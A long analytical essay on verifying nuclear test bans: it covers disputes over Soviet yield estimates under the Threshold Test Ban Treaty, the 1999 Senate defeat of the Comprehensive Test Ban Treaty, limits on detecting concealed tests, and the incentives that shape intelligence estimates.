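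Even with a correction of 0.45, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh suspected that properties of the rock or small errors in the formula explained this result, but admitted that nobody had yet demonstrated it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, published calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues. Although they used a smaller correction, 0.35, their average for the six largest tests was only 153 kilotons. They must have used somewhat different magnitudes or a different formula, so the yield estimates depended on more than the site correction.

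### The case for a violation

Critics of the treaty thought the government had invented the correction to excuse the Soviets. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) said the Carter White House had ordered it soon after the first apparent violations, and that it had cut the estimates in half. But the Alaskan explosion had shown the need for a correction 12 years earlier, even if the timing looks convenient. A White House trying to clear the Soviets would also probably have ordered a larger correction.

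The Heritage Foundation's best argument rested on comparing Soviet tests with one another, and did not depend on the correction. Signals from the same site pass through much the same rock, so analysts can compare the tests without knowing their exact yields. After 1978 the largest tests at Semipalatinsk were about twice as powerful as those of the previous two years. If the earlier tests were close to the limit of 150 kilotons, the later ones were close to 300. The later tests could be legal only if the Soviets had spent almost three years testing at less than half the limit, which the Heritage Foundation found hard to believe.

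The Soviets may have moved their larger tests. Before 1976 they held all of them at Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that tests at Semipalatinsk had followed a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty. If they did move the larger tests, the smaller explosions of 1976 and 1977 were normal for the site and don't show what the Soviets thought the limit allowed. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in Washington could confirm it.

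The Heritage Foundation also argued that the Soviets could hardly have deployed their new missiles without testing warheads well above 150 kilotons. But the treaty had left both countries free to conduct such tests for almost two years after the signing. The United States used that time to test warheads for its next generation of missiles, and its officials usually assumed that the Soviets had done the same.

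The new Soviet warheads were an argument for a larger correction. According to press reports of the National Intelligence Estimates, they had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. With the official correction, five large tests at Novaya Zemlya before the limit took effect were estimated at 600 to 800 kilotons, a range for which the Soviets had no known warhead. With a correction of 0.35, the estimates fell to 400 to 500 kilotons. If the Soviets tested these warheads at full power, the government's seismic estimates were inconsistent with its intelligence estimates of the warheads' yields.

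A better formula would probably not have persuaded the Heritage Foundation to support the treaty. The foundation wanted the United States to develop more powerful warheads and thought the treaty would harm American security even if verification were effective.

### What a "factor of two" meant

Officials described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that if the Soviets tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, about 95 percent of the estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Robert Barker, a Pentagon official who led the American negotiators, told senators in 1987 that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might have been as powerful as 300.

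That was a fair description of the error range, but it made 300 kilotons sound like a yield the Soviets could safely test. A 300-kiloton test had only about a 1-in-40 chance of being measured at 150 kilotons or less. It was just as likely to be measured at 600 or more, and the Soviets could not control the direction of the error.

Barker still had a good reason to want greater accuracy. Suppose the United States accuses the Soviets of a violation only when a legal 150-kiloton test would have at most a 1-in-40 chance of producing an estimate that high. If the uncertainty is a factor of two, the estimate must reach 300 kilotons, and a 300-kiloton test will produce an estimate that high only half the time. If the uncertainty is a factor of 1.5, the threshold for an accusation falls to 225 kilotons, and the chance of detecting the violation rises to about 92 percent. The Office of Technology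 Assessment thought seismologists could already get close to a factor of 1.5 by combining several types of wave.

These calculations don't account for an error in the site correction, which would push every estimate in the same direction. To fix that error, analysts need to know the true yield of at least one explosion at the Soviet site.

Under the treaty, the two countries would exchange the yields of two past tests in each testing area, but only after ratification. Senators were reluctant to approve the treaty partly because they doubted the yield estimates, so the United States did not get the data that might have improved those estimates. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviets could supply false yields. This was a reasonable worry that an independent measurement could remove.

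### The 1987 split

By 1987 the agencies were evenly divided on whether the Soviets had probably violated the treaty, according to Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense's office thought the Soviets probably had, while State, the Energy Department and the CIA disagreed. Hafemeister attributes the split to the site correction and says the value in use was still much too low. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation.

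Hafemeister believes the process was politicized to relieve pressure on the United States to join the complete test ban Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing. He took part in the dispute, and his department lost, so his account of the other side's motives should be read with some caution. His position on the technical question has better support. In February 1987 a verification expert from the Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, testified that its statistical studies showed that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons.

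The agencies on the other side gave some of their reasons in public. Defense Department witnesses argued that a violation of 300 to 450 kilotons would now matter militarily, because most Soviet long-range missiles carried warheads of around 500 kilotons. That is a reason to worry about a violation, but it doesn't show that one took place. In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the arms control agency, told a House committee that the "totality of evidence" had strengthened the finding. When members asked him to explain, he said that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond a reasonable doubt, and that this was why it considered a violation likely.

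This doesn't follow. A government that can't confirm compliance should want better measurements, but its uncertainty is not evidence of cheating. The three agencies may have had stronger arguments in classified papers, but outsiders had trouble judging even the published testimony. When the seismologist Paul Richards told a House committee in 1986 that the government had recently revised its position, censors removed the key words from his testimony, and Evernden and Marsh had to guess at them.

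### The measurements of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on the spot with a system called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a hole about ten meters from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the technicians estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. But if they are wrong by one meter about the distance to the bomb, their estimate can be off by about 50 kilotons.

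In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site. CORRTEX measurements of the first test, in Nevada, gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, The Washington Post reported. American officials insisted that the test was legal. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, which the Americans had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons.

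CORRTEX was supposed to be accurate to within about 30 percent, so its reading did not show an American violation. The same allowance for error applied to Soviet tests that appeared slightly over the limit. When the Office of Technology Assessment used one method for both countries, about ten tests on each side appeared to exceed 150 kilotons.

The Soviet explosion followed on 14 September at Semipalatinsk. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from its seismic waves. American scientists had also measured the yield at the site. With an independent yield and a magnitude for the same explosion, they could work out the constant for Semipalatinsk directly instead of inferring it from the temperature of rock deep underground.

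Hafemeister says that the measurements showed the higher correction was right and changed the government's position, though he thinks a more open scientific debate could have changed it earlier. He may be right, since the seismologists had been close to the answer for years. But most senators could not judge a dispute about how rock absorbs P waves, and had to choose which experts to trust. That let the argument over Soviet intentions and a complete test ban continue as a dispute about the size of the correction. A measurement taken beside the bomb was much easier to accept, especially as the administration had chosen the method.

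The public still could not repeat the calculation because the United States refused to release the yields from the Soviet experiment and five earlier Soviet tests, although a Soviet official reportedly said that Moscow had no objection. Van der Vink and Paine found other evidence in a Soviet journal, which had published the yields of many past tests. A station in Norway had good seismic records for four of them, and the seismic estimates for all four agreed with the published yields to within 30 percent. Four tests are not many, and the yields came from the Soviets, but the result again suggests that seismic estimates were better than officials had claimed.

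### Ratification in 1990

In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations. Its new report said only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. Hafemeister describes this as a reversal, but the new wording still left open the possibility of Soviet violations.

In September 1990, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence was similarly careful in *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. It said that better knowledge of Soviet geology, new methods and on-site measurements had lowered the estimated yields of past and current tests. The committee could now rule out any major violation. It found the record consistent with either full compliance or "a few slight violations", for which it saw no clear military reason.

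To prepare for the review, the committee had asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to tell the intelligence agencies what level of cheating would be militarily significant, so that their estimate could take it into account. Two years later, the committee also wanted the military judgment to come before the intelligence estimate for START, but that did not happen.

New protocols, signed in June 1990, allowed inspectors to be at the test site for explosions above 35 kilotons and to take shock-wave measurements of those above 50 kilotons. To hide a large explosion, a tester would now have to make it look like one of about 35 kilotons instead of 150. The committee thought the Soviets might do this by setting off a 300-kiloton explosion in a huge cavity, but digging the cavity secretly would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Soviets could still slightly exceed the 150-kiloton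 limit without the United States being certain.

The Senate consented unanimously on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test a month later, so inspectors had almost nothing left to measure there under the procedures that the two governments had spent years negotiating.

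## The 1999 test ban vote: how small a test could escape detection, and whether it mattered

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty left tests below 150 kilotons legal, so American monitors did not have to find the small ones. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty bans all nuclear tests, even one that releases only as much nuclear energy as a pound of TNT. When the Senate considered the treaty in October 1999, both sides accepted that a country could carry out some tests without getting caught. They disagreed about how large those tests could be and whether such tests would matter.

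### Why the ban has no lower limit

The nuclear powers originally wanted an exception for very small tests. Stephen Ledogar, the chief American negotiator, described the negotiations at a hearing on 7 October, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000). The United States had asked for a tiny allowance, because its scientists had enough experience to learn something from almost no yield. The others wanted more, and Russia insisted on 10 tons. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to any exception. President Clinton dropped the American request in August 1995, and Russia followed in April 1996. Ledogar said the five nuclear powers had agreed on a precise rule that allows an experiment only if it produces no nuclear yield.

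A test too small to detect is legal under a 150-kiloton limit but violates a total ban, and some tests will always be too small to detect. Richard Shelby, the Alabama Republican who chaired the Intelligence Committee, told the hearing he was not confident that the United States could detect "any and all" prohibited explosions. He was right, but no total ban could meet that standard. His vice chairman, the Nebraska Democrat Bob Kerrey, asked instead whether the United States would detect testing that could shift the nuclear balance, and said it would.

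Ronald Lehman, a former director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, would have preferred a yield limit that was easier to verify. Such a limit would have allowed the tests that are hardest to detect, but it would also have revived the old argument about how to convert seismic readings into yields. With a limit of zero, monitors only have to show that an explosion was nuclear.

### What the network could detect

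The treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations. Some record shaking in the ground, some detect sound waves from explosions in the oceans and the atmosphere, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The plan put 31 stations in Russia, 11 in China and 17 in the Middle East, where the United States could not simply have built its own.

Richard Garwin, a physicist who had helped create the first thermonuclear weapons, told the committee that the network would have a good chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, and much smaller ones in some places. He said that on 23 September 1999, background noise at seismic stations in Scandinavia was so low that they could have detected a test of about one ton at Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site. That is a thousandth of the worldwide figure, but it applies to a closely watched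 site on a day with little background noise.

Detecting an explosion is also easier than identifying it as nuclear. Garwin conceded that seismologists could not distinguish 200 pounds of ordinary explosive from the same charge with a pound of nuclear yield added. Paul Robinson, director of the Sandia weapons laboratory, testified that monitors were very unlikely ever to identify tests below a kiloton as nuclear. His testimony appears in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*, in which Daryl Kimball, who supported the treaty, analyzed its defeat.

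Shelby expected the network to take eight to ten years to complete and said it was not designed to catch a country trying to hide a test. He feared that its data would "muddy the waters" when the United States had its own, better evidence. The planners were aiming to finish the network in 2001, but it was only about 60 percent complete in 2006, so Shelby's estimate was closer than theirs.

If the data looked suspicious, a member could ask for an on-site inspection, which needed the votes of 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council. Shelby doubted that the United States could get 30 votes before the evidence disappeared. Carl Levin, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, answered that most of the likely council members were countries the United States relied on every day. Shelby also said the inspected country could put areas of up to 50 kilometers off limits.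 The treaty's protocol allows 50 square kilometers in total, roughly a square seven kilometers on a side.

### Hiding a test in a cavity

Opponents' most important technical argument dated from the test ban talks of 1958 to 1960. Edward Teller, a leading hydrogen bomb designer who opposed a ban, asked Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist, to work out how a country might hide an underground test. Latter's calculations led to the idea of decoupling, or setting off the bomb in a large cavity to weaken its seismic signal.

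A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and melts the rock around it, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. If the pressure on the walls is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter's calculations suggested that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300.

The United States tried muffling an explosion this way in a Mississippi salt dome. A 5.3-kiloton explosion in 1964 left a cavity, and two years later a 380-ton explosion inside it produced a signal about 70 times weaker than it would have in solid salt. With the same reduction, a 1-kiloton test would produce a signal like that of a 14-ton test in solid salt.

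The volume of the cavity has to grow in proportion to the yield, which makes large tests much harder to hide. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that hiding 5 kilotons in salt would take a cavity about 86 meters across. By the same rule, making a 70-kiloton test look like 1 kiloton to the network would take a cavity more than 200 meters across. The tester would have to dig it deep underground, get rid of the rock or brine without satellites detecting it, and keep radioactive gas from leaking out.

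### What each side claimed

Six former defense secretaries wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the treaty: James Schlesinger, Frank Carlucci, Donald Rumsfeld, Dick Cheney, Caspar Weinberger and Melvin Laird. They said that tests below 1 kiloton could go undetected and still be useful, and that a country could hide "significantly larger" tests in a cavity. In defense of the treaty, Levin quoted Defense Secretary William Cohen, who admitted that the United States could not detect every hidden test but said it did not need to, because it would detect the number and size of tests that could undermine the American deterrent.

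| Speaker | Yield | Place | Evasion assumed | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former defense secretaries (against) | Below 1 kiloton | Not stated | None stated | Can escape detection and be militarily useful |
| Former defense secretaries (against) | "Significantly larger" | Not stated | Cavity | Can escape detection or pass for a mining blast or earthquake |
| Robinson (for, with conditions) | Below 1 kiloton | Not stated | None stated | Could help with some designs; monitors unlikely ever to identify it as nuclear |
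| Garwin (for) | 1 kiloton | Anywhere | None stated | Good chance of detection |
| Garwin (for) | 100 tons | Not stated | None stated | Network might sometimes miss it; little value to the tester |
| Garwin (for) | A few pounds | Anywhere | None needed | Network would very likely miss it; minor value |
| Cohen (for) | Not stated | Not stated | Any | Some tests missed, but none that could undermine the deterrent |

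None of these claims includes a percentage, and several leave out the place or the yield. Garwin and the former secretaries nearly agree about an ordinary test of a few hundred tons, which monitors might detect in one country and miss in another. Their technical disagreements were about how large a test a cavity could hide and what a weapon designer could learn from a small test.

Supporters on the Senate floor made much the same concessions as Cohen. Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, said very small tests and larger decoupled ones might not be detected with confidence (Congressional Record, 1999), but he thought the treaty's benefits far outweighed this risk. Arlen Specter, one of the four Republicans who voted for it, said verification would miss some low-yield weapons and that the decision meant balancing risks (Congressional Record, 8 October 1999).

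Opponents used these admissions. In a *Senate Floor Speech*, Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, accurately quoted Cohen's statement that the United States could not detect every hidden test. But Cohen's argument depended on his claim that it did not need to detect every one.

### Novaya Zemlya and the new intelligence estimate

The weekend before the hearings, The Washington Post reported that Russia might be conducting very small nuclear tests at Novaya Zemlya, and that the CIA could not monitor tests there precisely enough to tell whether they were nuclear or conventional. Shelby added that Russia was reportedly developing a new low-yield weapon there. He also cited public statements by a senior Russian official as evidence that Russia intended to continue very small tests and did not think the treaty banned them. Ledogar insisted that Russia had plainly committed itself to a total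 ban. Better seismometers could not resolve that disagreement, because it was about how Russia understood the treaty.

In August 1997 American officials suspected that a small tremor near the site was a Russian test. Seismologists placed it under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the site, and a panel convened by the CIA concluded that it was not nuclear.

In July 1997, the intelligence agencies estimated how well they could monitor the treaty. Shelby said the estimate was not encouraging, and that new information would make its conclusions "even more pessimistic". John Warner, the Virginia Republican who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the agencies had decided on their own initiative to update it but would not finish until early 2000. Levin cited the unfinished update as a reason to postpone the vote. It was a good reason to postpone but a weaker one to vote no, because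 nobody knew how much the estimate would change or at what yields.

Kerrey replied that the agencies were always revising such estimates and that no final report was coming. He also said there would never be enough seismometers to catch a country "cheating at the margins". Levin said Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had seen the up-to-date intelligence and still supported the treaty. Officials and senators who had read the same classified material disagreed about what it implied, much as senators had over SALT II. The Intelligence Committee did not help settle the disagreement, because it had time for only one two-hour hearing and wrote no report.

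### What a small test is good for

A country doesn't need to test a simple nuclear weapon. Garwin pointed out that the United States had dropped the Hiroshima bomb, which weighed about 9,000 pounds and yielded roughly 15 kilotons, without testing its design. By 1957, after many tests, the United States had a two-stage thermonuclear weapon that weighed about 400 pounds and yielded 74 kilotons. Garwin's main claim was that nobody could confidently move from the first design to the second without tests that the network would catch.

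He drew on a 1995 study by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. Garwin and several experienced weapon designers helped write the study, which reviewed the record of more than 1,000 American tests. It found little use for tests below four pounds of yield, because designers would have to alter a weapon drastically to make its yield so small. Tests of up to 100 tons gave partial and possibly misleading results.

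Modern weapons contain a gas that undergoes fusion and boosts the first stage of the explosion. A test of around 500 tons is more informative than a smaller one because it can show whether this gas ignites. JASON called ignition a critical step in reaching the first stage's full yield. It said such tests could add to long-term confidence in American weapons, but only if the United States kept repeating them. Certifying the repair of a serious defect might require a test of more than 10 kilotons.

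These findings partly support the former secretaries. A test below a kiloton could be useful to a country that already had advanced designs, although JASON was considering how to maintain American weapons, not whether such tests could help create a new threat to the United States. Garwin also acknowledged that Russian experts were interested in weapons with yields of only a few tons, and that Russia might test these undetected. He thought such a weapon would not lead the United States to resume testing, and that Russia could build it with or without a treaty. Shelby accepted the same physics but considered the prospect alarming.

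Henry Kissinger raised a different doubt in a letter to the committee. The treaty had no end date, and he did not see how supporters could be sure that small tests would remain unimportant as technology advanced. This objection is reasonable, though the treaty let a country withdraw if its supreme national interests required it.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that without a treaty, other countries could test "without cheating, and without limit". Her argument required opponents to explain how American security would improve if a country could conduct the same small test openly, but it didn't refute anyone's detection estimate.

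### A vote with 12 days' notice

Jesse Helms, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to hold hearings on the treaty until the administration sent him two unrelated sets of agreements. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked for hearings, and in September one of them threatened to hold up the Senate's business. Trent Lott, the Republican majority leader, then surprised them by offering a quick vote. On 1 October the Democrats accepted a deal that allowed a vote as early as 12 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*. The deal let each party's leader propose only one amendment.

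The opponents probably already had the votes. Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, and Schlesinger had spent the summer quietly lobbying undecided senators. Kyl later said that 34 senators were committed against the treaty by 14 September, three weeks before the hearings began. He was on the winning side and gave this account to a conservative magazine after the vote, but it would explain why Lott abruptly stopped blocking the treaty and offered to schedule it. Kimball says the treaty's supporters did not know about the lobbying and had thought a sudden vote unlikely.

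The hearings on the test ban treaty took three days, spread over several committees, whereas the INF Treaty had received 23 days of committee hearings and nine days on the floor. Once the Democrats realized they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote, and 62 senators signed a letter asking for a delay. Lott wanted Clinton to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency, and Clinton refused. On 12 October the two parties' leaders nearly agreed on a compromise, but changing the schedule required unanimous consent, which Helms, Kyl and a few other conservatives would not give.

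### Keeping American weapons reliable

The former secretaries' letter first argued that the treaty's "one dominant, inescapable result" would be declining confidence in American nuclear weapons, which contain thousands of parts that age. It turned to undetected tests only near the end. Carlucci and Weinberger had used similar reasoning eleven years earlier, when they reassured senators that any hidden Soviet SS-20s would become unreliable without flight tests.

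The government planned to maintain its weapons through the Stockpile Stewardship Program, which combined inspections, experiments and computer simulation and cost about $4.5 billion a year. The laboratory directors told the Armed Services Committee that they were entering "uncharted waters". When Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty if Congress fully funded the program and adopted the administration's safeguards.

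Both sides cited statistics on nuclear tests and weapon defects. The former secretaries quoted a government report's finding that about a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests to resolve problems that arose after deployment. Kimball cited a laboratory study in which tests had found fewer than 1 percent of about 830 defects. These figures are compatible, because inspectors can find a fault without a test and still want a test to confirm the repair. Garwin added that the defects found by testing were in weapons that had entered service without the normal development tests, and that the United States no longer had any such weapons.

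Clinton had set six safeguards in 1995 as conditions for joining the treaty. In the first three, he promised to fund the stewardship program, keep the weapons laboratories modern and maintain the ability to resume testing. In two others, he promised better monitoring research and better intelligence on foreign nuclear programs, but neither set a detection level the government had to reach. Under the last, Safeguard F, the President would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if the secretaries of defense and energy could no longer certify an essential type of weapon.

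Senator Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, doubted that any president would use Safeguard F, since the United States had never left an arms treaty that way. Troy Wade, a former nuclear weapons official, said that using it would show America's enemies that American weapons had a serious problem. He also recalled that the government had promised, with the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, to stay ready to resume them, but had let the promise lapse because keeping it was expensive. The Democrats used their one permitted amendment to add the six safeguards to the resolution. But the two sides never negotiated over the safeguards, although they had negotiated over inspections during the INF debate.

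### How far verification explains the result

Shelby said he opposed the treaty primarily because the United States could not monitor it well enough. The former secretaries gave more weight to concerns about the stockpile, which perfect detection would not have resolved. Warner raised both objections.

The timing suggests that the hearings changed few minds, but verification could still have mattered, because Kyl and Schlesinger may have used the same arguments in private. The party split is more revealing, since 44 of the 45 Democrats voted for the treaty and 50 of the 54 Republicans voted against it, although senators in both parties could read the same classified testimony. Warner himself told Specter that the record could support a vote either way, depending on how a senator looked at the evidence.

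Verification was therefore probably one reason many Republicans voted no, but the deciding reason for only a few. A longer debate might have won over some of the senators who had asked for a delay, since at least 14 of them did not vote for the treaty. But it fell 19 votes short, and would have failed even if all 62 of those senators had voted for it. After the vote, many opponents said they supported the existing halt in American testing, and Warner saw "no technical urgency" to end it, according to the State Department's International Information Programs. Their objection was to making the halt permanent.

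### What the National Academies found

After the vote, Clinton asked General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to deal with senators' objections, and Shalikashvili requested a technical review from the National Academy of Sciences. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) concluded that the completed network could reliably detect and identify an unconcealed 100-ton test in hard rock anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa or North America. At Novaya Zemlya the figure was 10 tons or less. It also concluded that, even using cavities or other methods of concealment, a country could not confidently hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons.

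Garwin's worldwide figure of 1 kiloton now looks cautious. The former secretaries were right that a country could hide a test below 1 kiloton, but their phrase "significantly larger" looks exaggerated unless they meant something like 2 kilotons. They were, however, writing before most of the network existed.

The Academies' second review, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty: Technical Issues for the United States* (2012), found that monitoring had improved substantially. On the same continents, a country that wanted no more than a 10 percent chance of detection would have to keep even a fully decoupled test below 1 kiloton. A government willing to accept a 50 percent chance could test something larger.

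Harold Brown's "double bind" for SALT II held only if any Soviet violation large enough to matter was too large to hide. By JASON's figures, a test becomes somewhat useful at about 500 tons. By the Academies' figures, a country might hide a test of up to 1 kiloton, or perhaps 2. These ranges overlap, so Cohen's claim did not fully hold. But only a country with advanced weapons could make much use of a test in the overlap, and the 2002 review judged that such countries could add little to the threat they already posed. Both reviews found that a country developing thermonuclear weapons for the first time would need larger tests, which would be very hard to hide.

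North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, and more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded it. About two weeks later, a station in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon from the explosion. The next test, in 2009, was larger and produced clear seismic signals, but the network found no radioactive gas. North Korea announced all six of its tests between 2006 and 2017 and made no serious attempt to disguise them. They are good evidence that the network can detect an ordinary test of under a kiloton, but they don't show how well it would detect a decoupled one.

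### Accusations against Russia and China

In May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was "probably" not observing the zero-yield standard. Two weeks later his agency said more firmly that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. Neither Ashley nor the agency gave a date or size for any test, and Russia denied the charge. The network had reported no Russian test, but that is little evidence against the charge, since the network could easily miss an explosion of a few pounds or even a few tons.

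The charge against China is more specific. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had conducted a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to conceal it, according to Piotrowski's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Just before this, he mentioned President Trump's announcement about resuming American tests. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later put the magnitude at about 2.75, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reported. Yeaw had "virtually no doubt" that it was an underground explosion, according to bne IntelliNews' *US official confident China shook Kazakhstan with underground nuclear weapons test* (2026). China denied the accusation.

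The CTBTO, which runs the monitoring network, at first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. On 17 February its head, Robert Floyd, said in a statement (CTBTO, 2026) that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. He said the network could identify tests of about 500 tons or more, and that these events were far below that level. The data were too weak to establish their cause. The coordinates he gave are almost 60 kilometers apart, though locations for such faint signals are probably very uncertain.

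Jack Evernden and Gerald Marsh's formula for Soviet tests, with their correction of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk, gives a yield of about 8 tons for an ordinary test of magnitude 2.75. If a cavity weakened the signal by a factor of 70, the yield would be nearly 600 tons, which is large enough to be useful by JASON's account. Both estimates are rough, because Evernden and Marsh did not devise the formula for explosions this small and the rock at China's Lop Nur test site may be different. The seismic record alone can't show which yield is right, or whether there was a nuclear explosion at all.

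CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* also found nothing conclusive to support or disprove the accusation. If the treaty had been in force, the United States could have asked for an on-site inspection soon after the tremor. It is not in force partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

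## Who gains from a high or a low estimate

Thomas DiNanno accused China of a hidden nuclear test just after bringing up President Trump's announcement about resuming American tests. New American tests are easier to defend if China has already conducted one. That doesn't make the accusation false, but it is a reason to examine the evidence closely. Almost everyone who tells senators how likely a violation is to be detected also has a stake in how they vote.

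### What each participant wants

Once a president has signed a treaty, the president's officials want a high estimate, because a low one suggests that they negotiated badly. When they oppose a treaty, they want a low estimate. The Reagan administration accused the Soviets of "likely" testing violations while it was opposing a complete test ban, and soon afterward assured senators that it could effectively verify the INF Treaty. Both claims could have been correct, but each suited the administration's policy. Officials who give a high estimate risk embarrassment if a violation later goes undetected, although most of them have moved to other jobs by then.

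Intelligence agencies are still around to be blamed when an estimate proves wrong. If an agency tells senators that it has a 90 percent chance of finding hidden missiles and then misses some, its critics will quote the 90 percent. An estimate of 50 percent would protect it from some of that criticism. A false warning usually does an agency less harm, partly because it is so hard to show that the warning was false. For example, nobody has ever proved that the Soviets did not have the extra SS-20s in the Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate.

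Suppose a missed violation harms an agency ten times as much as a false warning. The agency then does best to warn whenever it thinks the chance of a violation is above one in 11, or about 9 percent. A senator who takes the warning to mean a violation is probable will be badly misled. The scientists who recommended the low correction for Soviet tests in 1977 made a similar choice.

An agency can also lose by being too pessimistic. It may look incompetent, or senators may blame it for defeating a treaty that the president wants. Its safest answer is often that it can monitor the treaty if Congress pays for more satellites and analysts. The agencies' chiefs told Robert Dole roughly this in 1988, which may well have been true but was also the answer that served them best.

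The armed services can want different estimates for different parts of the same treaty. Doubts about detection help them argue for new weapons as insurance. But a high estimate of what satellites can detect protects the services' privacy, because it gives foreign inspectors less reason to visit American bases. The Joint Chiefs also judge how much cheating matters. They declined to give a number for START, and so avoided giving senators a figure that might later prove wrong.

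A complete test ban would stop the weapons laboratories from conducting nuclear tests, so low estimates of detection suit laboratory directors who want to keep testing. In 1999 they also had money at stake. Daryl Kimball argued in his analysis for the Arms Control Association that the laboratories stressed the difficulty of maintaining weapons without tests partly to get larger budgets. The directors' cautious testimony helped the treaty's opponents. Kimball wanted the treaty to pass, and his account of the laboratories' motives is a guess, since scientists who were honestly worried about aging weapons would have said much the same.

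A low estimate gives senators who oppose a treaty a reason for voting no that colleagues can accept without sharing the opponents' views on nuclear strategy. Some opponents also gain from the defeat itself. Senator Bob Smith, a New Hampshire Republican, objected to postponing the 1999 vote because the White House would claim to have saved the treaty. "There is no conservative victory in that," he said. Supporters want a high estimate, but they have to avoid promising perfect detection, because a single small violation could then discredit them.

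Advocacy groups have no satellites and won't face an inquiry if a violation goes unnoticed. They can lose credibility by exaggerating, but usually only with the few people who check.

### Choosing a threshold, a scenario and the evidence

Most of these people can get an estimate they like without lying, for example by choosing the threshold. In the illustrative example, the same sensors were far more likely to catch 40 hidden missiles than five.

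Advocates can also make detection look easier or harder by choosing the evasion scenario or the place. Kimball wrote that the test ban's monitoring network, together with American intelligence and civilian seismic stations, could monitor explosions of one ton or less, but he didn't say where. Richard Garwin's similar figure applied only to Novaya Zemlya on a quiet day, and the National Academies' later limit for the network across several continents was 100 times as high. Kimball was counting more sensors than the network's own, and he conceded that the very smallest tests might escape detection. Still, a reader could easily have taken one ton as a worldwide figure. The former defense secretaries' warning about cavities made detection look harder, and it gave no yield.

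People with access to secret evidence can also choose which parts to release. In April 1979 the Carter administration released its tracking data on a Soviet missile test to reassure senators. The leak of Stansfield Turner's five-year estimate that month worried them. Neither disclosure showed how well the United States could verify the treaty's limits.

A report can also be selective about public facts. The March 1993 compliance report gave four pages to Soviet violations of the INF Treaty and about a fifth of a page to Soviet compliance, according to Hafemeister. It left out figures that a Senate committee had already published, which showed that the Soviets had removed missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, compared with 856 for the United States. A senator who relied on the report would have learned far more about missiles parked in the wrong place than about the missiles the Soviets destroyed.

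### Delay

An accurate estimate is of little use if it arrives after the decision. The updated test ban estimate of 1999 came too late because the Senate's Republican leaders first delayed and then hurried. On 10 September Trent Lott warned against a "rush to judgment" on the treaty, but by the end of the month he had proposed ten hours of debate with six days' notice.

The CIA's *INF Deployment* (1993), a secret study that the agency later declassified, describes a better-documented case of delay. It covers 1978 to 1983, when the United States was trying to persuade its European allies to accept new American missiles in answer to the SS-20. Before an intelligence paper went out, other agencies could review it and agree to the text, a step called coordination. Early in the Reagan administration, Richard Perle and his aides at the Pentagon disregarded any analysis suggesting that the Soviet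 threat to Western Europe was leveling off or declining. According to the study, they tried to stifle such papers by refusing to coordinate on them until it was too late to use them at NATO meetings or in talks with the Soviets.

With this method, a paper could come out with every figure intact, but after the meeting analysts had written it for. The Pentagon didn't have to win an argument about the evidence.

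In the first half of 1983, five years before a similar dispute reached the Senate, the CIA and the Defense Department were also "at loggerheads" over how many SS-20s the Soviets had or planned to have. Relations improved by the middle of the year, apparently because Perle and other officials decided that the CIA's analysts were not pushing an agenda.

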